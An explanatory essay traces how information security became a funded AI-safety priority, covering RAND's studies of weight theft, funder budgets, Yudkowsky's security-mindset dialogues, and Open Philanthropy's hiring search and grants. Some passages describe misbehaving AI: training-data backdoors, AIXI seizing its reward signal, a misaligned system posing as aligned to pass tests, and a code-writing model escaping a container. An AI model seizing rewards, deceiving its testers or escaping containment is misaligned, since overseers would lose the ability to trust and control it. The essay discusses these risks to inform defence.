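# How information security became a funded priority in AI safety

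## What information security is, and how AI safety work gets funded

Information security, or infosec, is the work of keeping unauthorised people and programs from reading, changing or disabling information and the systems that hold it. It is an established profession, but few of its members have worked in AI safety, the much younger field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In June 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser reported in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that their employer, Open Philanthropy, had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 and had not found one. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In 2026 the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, reserved for AI security the first cohort of its *Navigators Incubator*, which pays people to plan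 and found new projects.

### What there is to protect

NIST, the US standards agency, defines information security as protection meant to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. The wording comes from federal law, and the U.S. Code also defines each term. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". An AI company loses it when an intruder copies an unreleased model. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". A model loses its integrity if someone slips doctored examples into the training data so that it misbehaves on a cue only the attacker knows, even if nothing is stolen. Availability means "timely and reliable access" to information. An attacker who knocks out the data centre that serves a model cuts off that access for every customer at once.

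These goals can conflict. A model on a disconnected machine in a vault would be hard to steal, but paying customers couldn't use it. In its study of how to protect AI models from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) points out that companies usually have to keep commercial models reachable online, which limits how far they can isolate them.

RAND confined that study to model weights, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until a model's outputs are good. The largest models' weights fill a file of terabytes, which is the product of everything the company spent on data, computing power and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the finished model, which RAND estimated cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need computers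 and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of the network), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A stolen copy also comes without most of its owner's safeguards. A company that serves a model over the internet from its own machines can see and filter requests, close the accounts of people who abuse the model and correct its behaviour later. A thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids all of these controls. The stolen weights still include the trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but whoever holds them can remove that habit with further training. RAND therefore concluded that a thief could abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring". The owner cannot recall a file once others have copied it. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, and pointed to a Meta language model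 in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

RAND acknowledged that the case for guarding weights has limits. It does not apply to models whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. How much a theft matters to the public, as opposed to the company's shareholders, depends on how dangerous the model is. In 2024, RAND thought nobody yet knew how to assess that danger well.

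### Three kinds of work called "AI security"

Lab security means protecting an AI company's weights, code, networks and data centres, and controlling which staff can access the weights and code. Much of it has little to do with hacking. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines how companies could protect the techniques and know-how behind their models, which people can carry out in their heads. It identifies 44 routes by which such ideas could get out. Experts consulted for the study judged that even weak attackers could exploit the human routes, such as a careless conversation or a conference talk that gives away too much. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people know the whole of any idea. RAND grades protection in five levels by the strength of the attacker. At the upper levels,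 a company would have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, which would change how it does research, and it may need a government's help.

Machine learning security deals with attacks on the model itself, including inputs that trick it into errors, poisoned training data, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret signal triggers. The attacker may be an ordinary customer. A company could therefore have a well-protected data centre and a model that is easy to trick into misbehaving, or a model that resists every trick but has been copied to a foreign server. Information security and machine learning security overlap in some cases, such as when an employee tampers with training data.

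The phrase can also refer to using AI to break into systems or defend them. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser treated this as a separate topic and asked researchers to investigate whether AI would transform the world through automated hacking before it did so in other ways. By May 2026 the question was much less speculative. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, described Anthropic's model Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Such progress makes lab security harder because it gives attackers better tools.

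Any count of security grants has to separate these activities. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists Cybench, a set of tests that measures how well AI models can hack, as a success. A grant for Cybench is security funding in one sense, but it does not make any company's weights harder to steal. The change between 2018 and 2026 mainly concerns lab security, and Coefficient Giving expects its first incubator cohort to work mostly on the infrastructure of AI companies and data centres.

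### Who pays, and how they decide

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it wanted to advise more donors and had turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders could join. Its main partner remains Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Program officers, who specialise in a cause, look for projects, question the people behind them and recommend grants. Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and it sometimes declines opportunities that the staff rate highly.

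Few other organisations give on a comparable scale. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest. Many are best guesses from public information.

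| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |

Including the smaller funders in the same digest, giving in 2025 totals about $550 million, roughly 70 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. Some money may be counted twice, where one funder gives through another. Based on expected giving for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to a little over half.

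The organisation has acknowledged the drawbacks of such concentrated funding. In October 2025 it said that it and Good Ventures made up a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy, that it hoped others would correct its blind spots, and that it had been slow to act on the rising value of technical safety research. If nobody at the main funder knows a subject well, it can go unfunded for years without anyone deciding against it.

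Muehlhauser describes three ways a grant comes about at Coefficient Giving. Someone may send in a proposal, often in response to an open call. Staff may renew an earlier grant, preferably for more money if the work went well. Or they may decide that something is missing, recruit someone to found an organisation that will provide it, and help that organisation start.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance (the study of how companies and states should control AI) shows how an open call works. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which Coefficient Giving suggested they finish within an hour. If staff liked it, they asked for a full proposal, and a grant investigator then worked through the plan and budget with the applicant. A new grantee would typically get between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, with a possible renewal. Coefficient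 Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves. Muehlhauser says that finding gaps and recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

How a funder finds projects matters when the field lacks a discipline such as information security. An open call can bring in security projects only if people with security skills are already around to propose them. A funder that looks for gaps itself needs its own security expert, who knows what a well-defended laboratory would look like and can tell a good founder from one who only sounds convincing.

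### How to tell whether a discipline has standing

A discipline has standing with funders when its support does not depend on one sympathetic reader of one proposal. The easiest sign of this standing to look for is recurring funding. A funder may make a single grant as an experiment, but a larger renewal means that it looked at the results and wanted more. Public records of grants are incomplete. The *AI safety funder bulletin* could not put a figure on Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants, and security projects may have better reasons than most to stay unpublished, so the absence of a grant from a database is weak evidence that no grant was made.

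Specialist staff at the funder are stronger evidence that information security is a priority. Muehlhauser in 2026 gave "infosec expert" as an example of a role that more or less requires several years of experience, and named infosecurity as an area for which his team wanted to develop a strategy. A programme with its own name and application route is a further step. The governance call invited proposals on "cybersecurity for model weights", but only as one of five examples under one of six subject areas, so security engineers who applied were competing with everyone else proposing work on AI governance.

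Influence on the agenda is the most telling sign and the hardest to see from outside. It means that people with security training help choose which problems get funded, and perhaps what other grantees must do about their own security. Security work can be funded without this influence. For example, a funder might pay policy analysts for years to write about stolen model weights without ever asking an engineer which defences are worth building.

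Sociologists have studied how a group with a new intellectual programme wins a place in a field. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) drew on the study of social movements and on a range of successes and failures. They define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a programme of research or thought against resistance from others in the same community. They argue that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with their field's direction. It is more likely to succeed if it can get key resources: money, jobs, prestige, and sometimes rare equipment or data. It also needs places where its members can spend time with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and research retreats, and its members have to present their ideas in terms that address existing concerns in the field.

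If these conditions held for information security, someone AI safety researchers respected would have complained early about how the field treated security. Engineers and AI safety people would have met at fellowships or workshops, and there would have been a way of describing the work that tied it to catastrophe rather than to password policy. The condition about resources is harder to test because money is both part of the theory's explanation of success and one sign of success. A large grant cannot be evidence for both. If the complaints, the meeting places and the new description came before the money, that would be some evidence for the theory.

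The essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that Frickel and Gross generalise about helpful conditions but say very little about how particular institutions and networks bring a change about. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said that case studies by design do not produce knowledge that generalises, and that he wanted more comparative work. He also rejected the belief that the best new ideas drive science, arguing that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances around them. Luke Muehlhauser later helped to look for Open Philanthropy's security expert, but there is no record of whether Frickel and Gross's theory influenced his grantmaking.

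Resistance is the part of the theory that fits information security least well. Security engineers did not need AI safety funders to give their profession prestige or jobs, since it had plenty of both elsewhere. In 2019, the largest funder in the field was trying to hire a security engineer. A discipline can be missing from a field because insiders keep it out or because too few qualified people want to join, but "sidelined" describes only the first case.

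## The "security mindset" essays: borrowing an attitude from computer security

In November 2017, three months before Open Philanthropy began looking for a security expert, Eliezer Yudkowsky told people worried about AI that they needed to learn to think like one. He called this skill "security mindset", a phrase he took from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems smarter than people.

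In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) contrasted engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security people, who think about how to make them fail. He recalled opening a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted a tube of live ants. A friend was surprised that you could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send them to anyone you named. He also described SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables so that they can later prove ownership. He saw that he could instead paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

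Schneier suspected that the security mindset was far harder to teach than cryptography or even safecracking. But he praised a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. One of Kohno's students had noticed that a car dealership returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name.

Several engineers objected in the comments that anyone good at their job studies failure. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as lightning hitting a power line, while security people study what someone might do on purpose. He added that natural failures are often far more likely than malicious ones, so it can be wiser to listen to the engineer. Much of the later argument about AI is over whether training a model is more like dealing with natural failures or with a deliberate attacker.

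### Hiding a password, or not storing one

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a conversation between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Amber asks why security needs its own specialists when every programmer already tries to prevent unexpected behaviour. Coral asks her to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, that is about one in 10²³⁰⁰, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program can search for a bad input, and may find one. Coral considers this search more important than the attacker's malice. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a program into states its designer never imagined, so Yudkowsky can extend the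 argument from human attackers to AI.

Coral then divides Schneier's mindset in two. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each one. The deeper skill is guarding against mistakes in your own assumptions. Her example is a computer that checks users' passwords.

An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that an intruder will read the password file, and puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. This works only if nobody can read that part of the disk, and the code that protects it may have bugs because it gets little use. Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an intruder may steal that too. She could hide the key in another special place, encrypt it with a further key, and carry on until there were seven keys. The chances of an intruder getting each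 key are not independent, because someone who has read the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly and can get the other five in the same way. So even if each key had a one in ten chance of being stolen, the chance of losing all seven would be much higher than the one in ten million that independent chances would give. Each hiding place also needs more code, which may contain a bug that lets the intruder in.

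Coral's solution is to store only a one-way hash of the password, a value that is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to reverse. At each login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An intruder who copies the file still has no password to type in, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk. Coral would protect the file anyway, in case someone has secretly broken the hash function. She would also add a "salt", a random string hashed along with the password, so that a thief can't look up the stolen values in a ready-made table of common passwords.

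Yudkowsky calls the argument for a system's security its "safety-story". He wants it to rest on as few assumptions as possible, though he notes that two true assumptions are better than one false one. Coral has Amber practise on the claim that nobody can guess a password, and they replace it with checkable statements. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities. The system rejects attempts less than a second apart, no attack lasts a month, and no attacker opens 300,000 connections at once. Under these limits, an attacker can make at most about 800 billion guesses. Since 2⁵⁰ is more than a million billion, the chance of guessing a password is less than one in a thousand.

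That calculation also assumes, without saying so, that every guess goes through the login system. daozaich, a commenter who had worked as a security consultant, pointed out that someone who steals the password database can test guesses offline. He thought any password below 45 bits would then fall and anyone below 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. He also called the standard way of logging in "absolutely horrible", even with hashing and salt. The user still sends the password itself to the website, and a fake page or a leak from the server's memory can expose it. Cryptographers know how to let users prove they have a password without revealing it, but daozaich complained that nobody used a proper solution. If he was right, a shortage of people who can invent deep defences only partly explains why computers are insecure.

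Other readers with technical knowledge corrected Yudkowsky's examples. Coral praises OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, because its developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical hole. An OpenBSD user, whose comment Vadim Fomin passed on, replied that the system often crashes programs deliberately when they break a rule. These deliberate crashes spoil the example but fit the principle quite well, since the developers would rather stop a program than let it continue after an assumption has failed. niconiconi defended the use of several keys, because cryptographers can split a key among trustees so that a thief has to rob most of them, and the same bug doesn't expose all the pieces.

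The most important disagreement for funders was over whether the security mindset can be taught. Coral suspects that many people will never acquire the deeper skill. John_Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security class, replied that its exam scores formed one hump, not the two he would expect if people either had the talent or lacked it. He blamed poor security on incentives, since nobody gets promoted for silently preventing an attack. One set of exam scores is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky offered little beyond his own impressions and Schneier's speculation. A funder should look for a few exceptional people if the skill is rare and innate, but paying for training makes more sense if it can be taught.

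### The logistic success curve

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) came out the next day. In it, Amber has invested in a start-up that has $100 million to build drones for buying and selling goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market. Amber asks Coral to give him a few tips.

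Coral thinks tips would be nearly useless, because improvements multiply a project's odds of success instead of adding percentage points to its chances. If *x* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a logistic curve that is almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which would raise his chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per cent. The same fivefold improvement would take a project from 15 per cent to about 47 per cent.

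The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. A critic in the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* doubted that Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once, and said that people with a real security mindset are more sceptical of themselves. If the odds were instead 20 to 1 against, the same advice would raise the chance of success from about 5 to 20 per cent and would be well worth giving.

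Coral also insists that developers can't add security afterwards. She expects security to add at least two years or half the development time, whichever is less, and says that every part an attacker can reach, directly or indirectly, must be robust. The same critic cited Qubes, an operating system that keeps programs in separate compartments so that only the layer between them has to be nearly perfect. Another reader answered that Qubes works because its designers put security ahead of speed and convenience from the start. The critic accepted that this supported Coral's broader claim.

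A former fraud-prevention consultant questioned whether lax security was a mistake. Banks lose money to fraud every year, but the losses are a tiny part of their costs, and they can reimburse their customers. Yudkowsky has Coral concede something similar about software that can't destroy anything important. The argument for the full security mindset is therefore strongest when a single failure would be very hard to recover from, as Yudkowsky believed it would be with advanced AI.

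### From passwords to AI

Yudkowsky was writing about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The analogy with security starts from the premise that strong optimisation acts like an adversary. *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained alignment ideas, uses the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, imagined that programmers would train it by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal itself. It would need no hostility towards the programmers to do this, because its only aim is to maximise reward.

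The next premise is that such a search will find failures too rare or strange for the designer to anticipate. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed that an AI trying to compress its sensory data would do science and create art, both of which might help with compression. But the AI would score far better if it arranged to receive encrypted strings of zeros and then the key, because data that had looked like noise would then compress to almost nothing.

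Patches therefore don't make an AI safe. If programmers forbid one trick, the AI moves on to the nearest one they haven't forbidden. Yudkowsky wanted designs that don't rely on programmers foreseeing the tricks. For example, suppose an AI system can improve itself overnight. Its makers could estimate how fast it will improve and have someone watch it, ready to shut it down. Or they could build it to suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for approval, which would work however fast it improved.

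He also wanted developers to fix failures that look harmless. He took this idea from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Felten's example was companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control. Someone registered it and received their bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. A clever company might have foreseen this, but any company could have avoided it by using only domains it owned.

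A critic in the comments on Arbital thought the page treated two different problems as one. People may train a system to pursue a goal and regret getting exactly what they asked for, or they may train it for one goal and get a system that pursues another. The critic accepted that both problems were real, but saw no argument that the second resembles computer security. The page's author replied that a system with the wrong goal might deliberately pose as one with the right goal, so a good record in tests would prove little. The critic also said that some approaches to controlling AI would fail for simpler reasons, such as making a system 100 times as expensive to run, so it seemed sensible to find a workable approach first and adopt the security mindset later.

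### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent, rejected the analogy more thoroughly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023). He argued that machine learning is too strange a field for intuitions from computer security to be much use, mainly because the training process has no intelligence working against the developers. A computer defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks soon blocks almost none because the attackers adapt, whereas a training technique that produces a well-aligned AI 99 per cent of the time keeps doing so, because the mathematics of training doesn't change to defeat it.

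Pope granted that users try to trick AI models after release, but pointed out that the adversary there is the user, not the model. He also doubted that people who are good at breaking things would help alignment as much as they help security. When someone breaks into a computer, everybody can see it, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result shows that a method is broken.

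A reader replied that the training process may be neutral, but it searches a huge range of possible programs and could produce one that works against its makers. Developers therefore need the security mindset when they choose what to train for, before any such program exists. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but the two disagreed about how often training would produce one. The reader thought an aligned system was a narrow target that most training set-ups would miss. Pope thought researchers had already made enormous progress, mainly because large pretrained models generalise sensibly from limited instructions. A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* took a middle position. Nothing is trying to fool the developers at first, the commenter argued, but a random failure can turn into an adversary and then become hard to correct, so developers need great confidence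 in whatever is supposed to detect it.

Pope has the stronger argument about training itself, because nothing in training adapts to beat the developers. His 99 per cent figure is less reassuring, because developers would have to find out which system was the one in a hundred, and it might hide. None of this affects lab security, where intuitions from computer security apply directly because the people who steal model weights do adapt.

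### What the essays asked of security professionals

A funder can adopt the security mindset as an attitude for free, because anyone can read Schneier and start asking how a plan might fail. Using it as a research method takes more work. Senior researchers at MIRI would ask a newcomer to write a simple program that would do something useful, or destroy the world, on an impossibly powerful computer, and then argue about what the program really did. The Arbital page also recommends asking self-described AI safety experts which flaws they have found in other people's proposals. These practices create work for alignment researchers, but security engineers benefit only if the mindset is also a reason to hire them.

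For a new secure operating system, Coral wants experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority: "Three of them, one of ..." An outside adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure and would soon run out of influence. She also warns that investors who lack security skill can't recognise it in others, and would pick someone who talks soberly about cybersecurity and shows them a slide of banned passwords. One reader had seen a medical equipment company avoid this problem. It made a loyal developer its head of security, then sent him to training courses and hacker conferences for years, until he could judge consultants and hire real experts. At another large company the reader knew of, the security staff quit because they had too little influence.

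Those demands concerned fictional drones and operating systems. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) makes similar demands of companies that might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, the same month as the dialogues, but MIRI did not publish it until May 2022. One of its six dimensions is operational security (opsec), which he graded as follows.

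| Grade | What the project has in place |
|---|---|
| Token | Random people cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A little brother could not steal the secrets; staff encrypt files, and those on secret work sign non-disclosure agreements |
| Adequate | Major governments could not steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort; all staff pass clearance-style screening; the code runs in a server room cut off from outside networks, with cleared guards inside |
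| Excellent | Military-grade or national-security-grade protection |

Yudkowsky doubted that a project should seek the top grade, because the project would have to trust whoever supplied the protection. He thought it needed the "adequate" grade because he expected a period of at least a year when its AGI could destroy the world if somebody removed the safeguards, but could not yet prevent others from destroying it. If the code leaked to several governments or criminal groups during that period, he expected at least one of them to use it disastrously.

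This is strong evidence that the talk of security was more than rhetoric. Seven years before RAND's study of model weights, Yudkowsky was grading protection by the strength of the attacker and asking for guards, vetting and isolated machines. The idea was not entirely private, since a strategy summary that MIRI shared in 2017 listed "strong opsec" among the things an adequate AGI project would need. But Yudkowsky gave no budget or plan for reaching the higher grades. A commenter, lc, later supplied some of the missing detail. lc wrote that government clearances mainly filter out likely spies, so a project would also have to test whether its staff can keep secrets, for instance by offering one employee a bonus for extracting confidential information from another team.

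Yudkowsky considered "alignment mindset", another of the six dimensions, the hardest to achieve, and advised anyone starting an AGI project to talk to a brilliant computer security researcher before a brilliant machine learning researcher. He also wanted to recruit young security researchers into alignment, where they would have looked for flaws in plans for AI and left the protection of computer systems to others.

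The dialogues did reach a funder, as Zabel and Muehlhauser cited them in their 2019 post on security careers. But AI safety readers in 2017 gave practical security a lower priority. One commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* asked why better internet security wasn't a more important goal for the community, since hostile actors would copy and modify even a friendly AI. A reader who defended MIRI's approach replied that leaks and espionage were "relatively easy, though still very important". The reader argued that other groups could discover how to build AGI on their own, so stopping thieves would do little good unless the rest of the problem was also solved.

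## Open Philanthropy's search for a security expert and the call for security careers

Open Philanthropy began searching for a security expert in February 2018. The expert would judge which security measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, help grantees adopt them, and draw more security people into work on catastrophic risks. In June 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser reported that the job was still vacant in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. They suggested that some readers consider training for such work.

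### A vacancy in a seller's market

Senior security professionals kept telling Open Philanthropy that a talented expert might be choosing among several offers that paid six or seven figures and came with a large team and an interesting system to defend. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, said he had never seen such a hiring nightmare. His account appears in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of interviews from a career-advice nonprofit. When Karnofsky asked a security professional to look out for possible recruits, the professional laughed and said that everyone asked the same thing, and that all the good people already had exciting, well-paid jobs in which they barely had to work.

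The job was hard to fill partly because of pay, but also because a few years at a foundation would do less for a security expert's reputation than the same years at a large technology company. The duties didn't match a recognised job such as security analyst or chief information security officer (the executive in charge of a company's security), which puts off cautious applicants. Most people in those jobs defend a single organisation, but this expert would have to help Open Philanthropy and several grantees with quite different needs. Zabel and Muehlhauser also had trouble finding experienced people who readily adapted their usual thinking to threats involving advanced AI or biological weapons.

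Open Philanthropy knew little about the security profession and found candidates hard to evaluate, much like the investors in Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogues. Whoever it hired would probably see sensitive information and learn where its grantees were vulnerable. A grantee might also feel unable to refuse an expert sent by its funder, even if it had misgivings. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted to be more careful than a company hiring only for itself.

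One reader who had hired security consultants said it was no harder than other hiring. The reader thought that paying $200 an hour or more would probably get you someone who could secure an unusual set-up on Amazon's cloud service, and that the shortage might be of people who could invent new cryptography. Open Philanthropy replied that it mainly needed someone who could think through a targeted attack by a state, develop partly custom systems to withstand it, ask users how much inconvenience they could tolerate, and train them. It had tried a few consultants, but they had not met its needs.

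### What a theft could do

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and other capable attackers to target leading AI projects. If an attack succeeded, malicious or careless thieves might be the first to use transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). Theft could also make a race between developers more dangerous. A company that is well ahead can spend months on safety checks before releasing a model, but only if it trusts that nobody will copy the model in the meantime. If its security is poor, it may lose its lead during testing, which gives its managers a reason to cut the tests short.

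This partly answers the objection, raised under Yudkowsky's dialogues, that other groups could build AGI without stealing anything. Those groups would still need time, which a careful developer could use for tests. Zabel and Muehlhauser believed that most people who had studied advanced AI strategy for several years shared their concern about theft, although they disagreed about how large a concern it was.

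Biological research raised a similar problem. Someone studying defences against pathogens may write down gaps in order to close them, and a state weapons programme that stole the notes would learn about those gaps. Such fears were already limiting what Open Philanthropy and its grantees felt able to study.

Zabel and Muehlhauser also thought security experts could help with research. Rival AI projects or governments might agree to limits but not trust each other to keep them, and cryptographers could perhaps help them check. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might one day use one to show how it had used its computers without handing over its code.

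### Training people who already cared

Since the market wasn't supplying the right people, Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed that people who already worried about catastrophic risks should learn security. Such people would be more inclined to plan for attacks by states and less put off by the unusual job description. If they never found a relevant job, they would still have a lucrative profession. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested joining a strong security team at a company such as Google, or perhaps a government agency such as the American NSA or British GCHQ. They warned that the training would be very challenging, and that people should start it only if they could accept the risk of not finding a relevant job for a couple of years.

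At least one reader acted on the advice and got a six-month internal posting as a security engineer at Google. Another, who had taken some security courses and once tried to hire a security officer, suspected that following a career path was less likely to make someone good at security than at machine learning. This commenter suggested that it might be better to persuade established security people to care about catastrophic risks, though many of the security people the commenter knew thought those concerns were mistaken.

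Zabel and Muehlhauser thought there was probably room for about 3 to 15 security experts in 2019, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that it was "plausible" it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated. A reader who asked why some people advised against security careers was told that the main worry had been how few important jobs there would be. There would probably be fewer than in AI policy, according to the reply, but so few suitable people cared about these risks that even a rush of applicants might not meet the need.

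### Where the money went before 2023

While its search failed, Open Philanthropy did fund research described as "security" research. It gave $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning for Gary McGraw to classify known attacks on machine learning and analyse the design risks of such systems. It also gave Stanford $100,000 for work by the cryptographer Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy explained that machine learning security tests how models behave in the worst case, and is therefore a promising way to find out whether they are "doing the right thing" in general. It described the gift as a small nudge to the field.

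Most of the money was for research on adversarial robustness, which means making models that still work on inputs designed to fool them. Open Philanthropy gave $330,000 over three years to Dawn Song at UC Berkeley and $265,000 to Cihang Xie at UC Santa Cruz. It also spent $6,771 on a workshop on machine learning and computer security at a major AI conference. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California* lists $320,000 for Robin Jia, awarded in August 2021.

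Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* says a $25,000 gift to the Berkeley centre in July 2021 was for work on AI standards, so the centre's name can mislead readers about the purpose of the grants it received. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists a related grant of $300,000, and Open Philanthropy later added $20,000 for the centre.

These nine grants total about $1.5 million. Nearly $1.2 million was for machine learning security and the rest was for standards. None was for lab security, though Open Philanthropy may not have published every grant.

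### Excluded, or wanted and unstaffed?

In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026), the founder of an Australian AI security company recalls that effective altruists did not treat AI security as part of AI safety in 2020. The founder, who had also worked for Australia's cyber intelligence agency, started the company because they found no grant funding for AI security around 2023. This account is weak evidence, since the website LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rules on AI-written text, and Jia's three-year grant for research on attacks against models was still running in 2023. But the account is consistent with the funding history of lab security, for which no earlier grant is on record.

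The failed search is better evidence and suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted security work. A commenter on the 2019 post also circulated a survey on whether funding would help people enter the profession, and Open Philanthropy's staff could see the answers.

Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers in general, and lab security was one of many subjects that nobody had time for. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, the head of its AI governance grantmaking said he had put off hiring because his strategy kept changing and a new recruit's job might disappear. He wished he had started expanding the team by 2021 at the latest. Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson, who had investigated most of the machine learning security grants, had left for more direct work.

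But Open Philanthropy told the same audience that it aimed to pay at the 75th percentile of salaries at large foundations and did not try to match technology companies. Late in 2023, it advertised a security post in its biosecurity team for roughly $114,000 to $146,000, and preferred but did not require experience in information security. Another vacancy, at about $144,000, covered technical work on AI governance, with information security as one of six example topics. Two years later, Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, announced a job on information security, model testing and companies' safety frameworks that did not require technical expertise.

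There is no record of what Open Philanthropy offered in 2018, so it is unclear whether more money would have filled the job. But the organization described a market of six- and seven-figure salaries and then advertised near the bottom of that range, which meant accepting that most experts would turn it down. Lab security in these years is better described as wanted and unstaffed than as excluded, but Open Philanthropy did not want it enough to change how it paid people.

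### Ladish and Heim's appeal

By 2022, people inside AI companies were making the argument too. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim was an AI governance researcher at GovAI. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022), they asked the whole AI safety community, not only people choosing a career, to prioritise security. They thought a safe path to AGI would take an "extraordinary" security effort, because the attackers would include states and because security is hard for companies to add later.

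Much of the post explains why an AI company's attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in, is so difficult to defend. The paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 31 authors, and each developer of such a model has a laptop and some access to the model. The code usually runs on rented cloud computers. The core of Linux, a widely used operating system, has more than 20 million lines of code, any of which might contain a mistake. An intruder could also get in through a malicious browser plug-in or by persuading a help desk to reset someone's password.

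Ladish and Heim gave examples of a sophisticated attack and a simple one. Pegasus, spyware that an Israeli company sold to governments for millions of dollars, could take full control of an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. In 2020, hackers who were probably teenagers manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over accounts including those of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Better routine security could have prevented the Twitter attack or made it much more expensive. Ladish and Heim therefore first recommended ordinary measures, such as up-to-date devices, encryption and stronger login checks, though they expected that AI companies would also need background checks and some painful compromises.

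Ladish and Heim also discussed the security mindset. They said a company fails to apply it if it fears that a model that writes code could be dangerous, but decides that it is safe to run the model inside a software container, a standard way of separating one program from the rest of a computer. The example is close to both alignment and lab security because the possible intruder is the company's own model.

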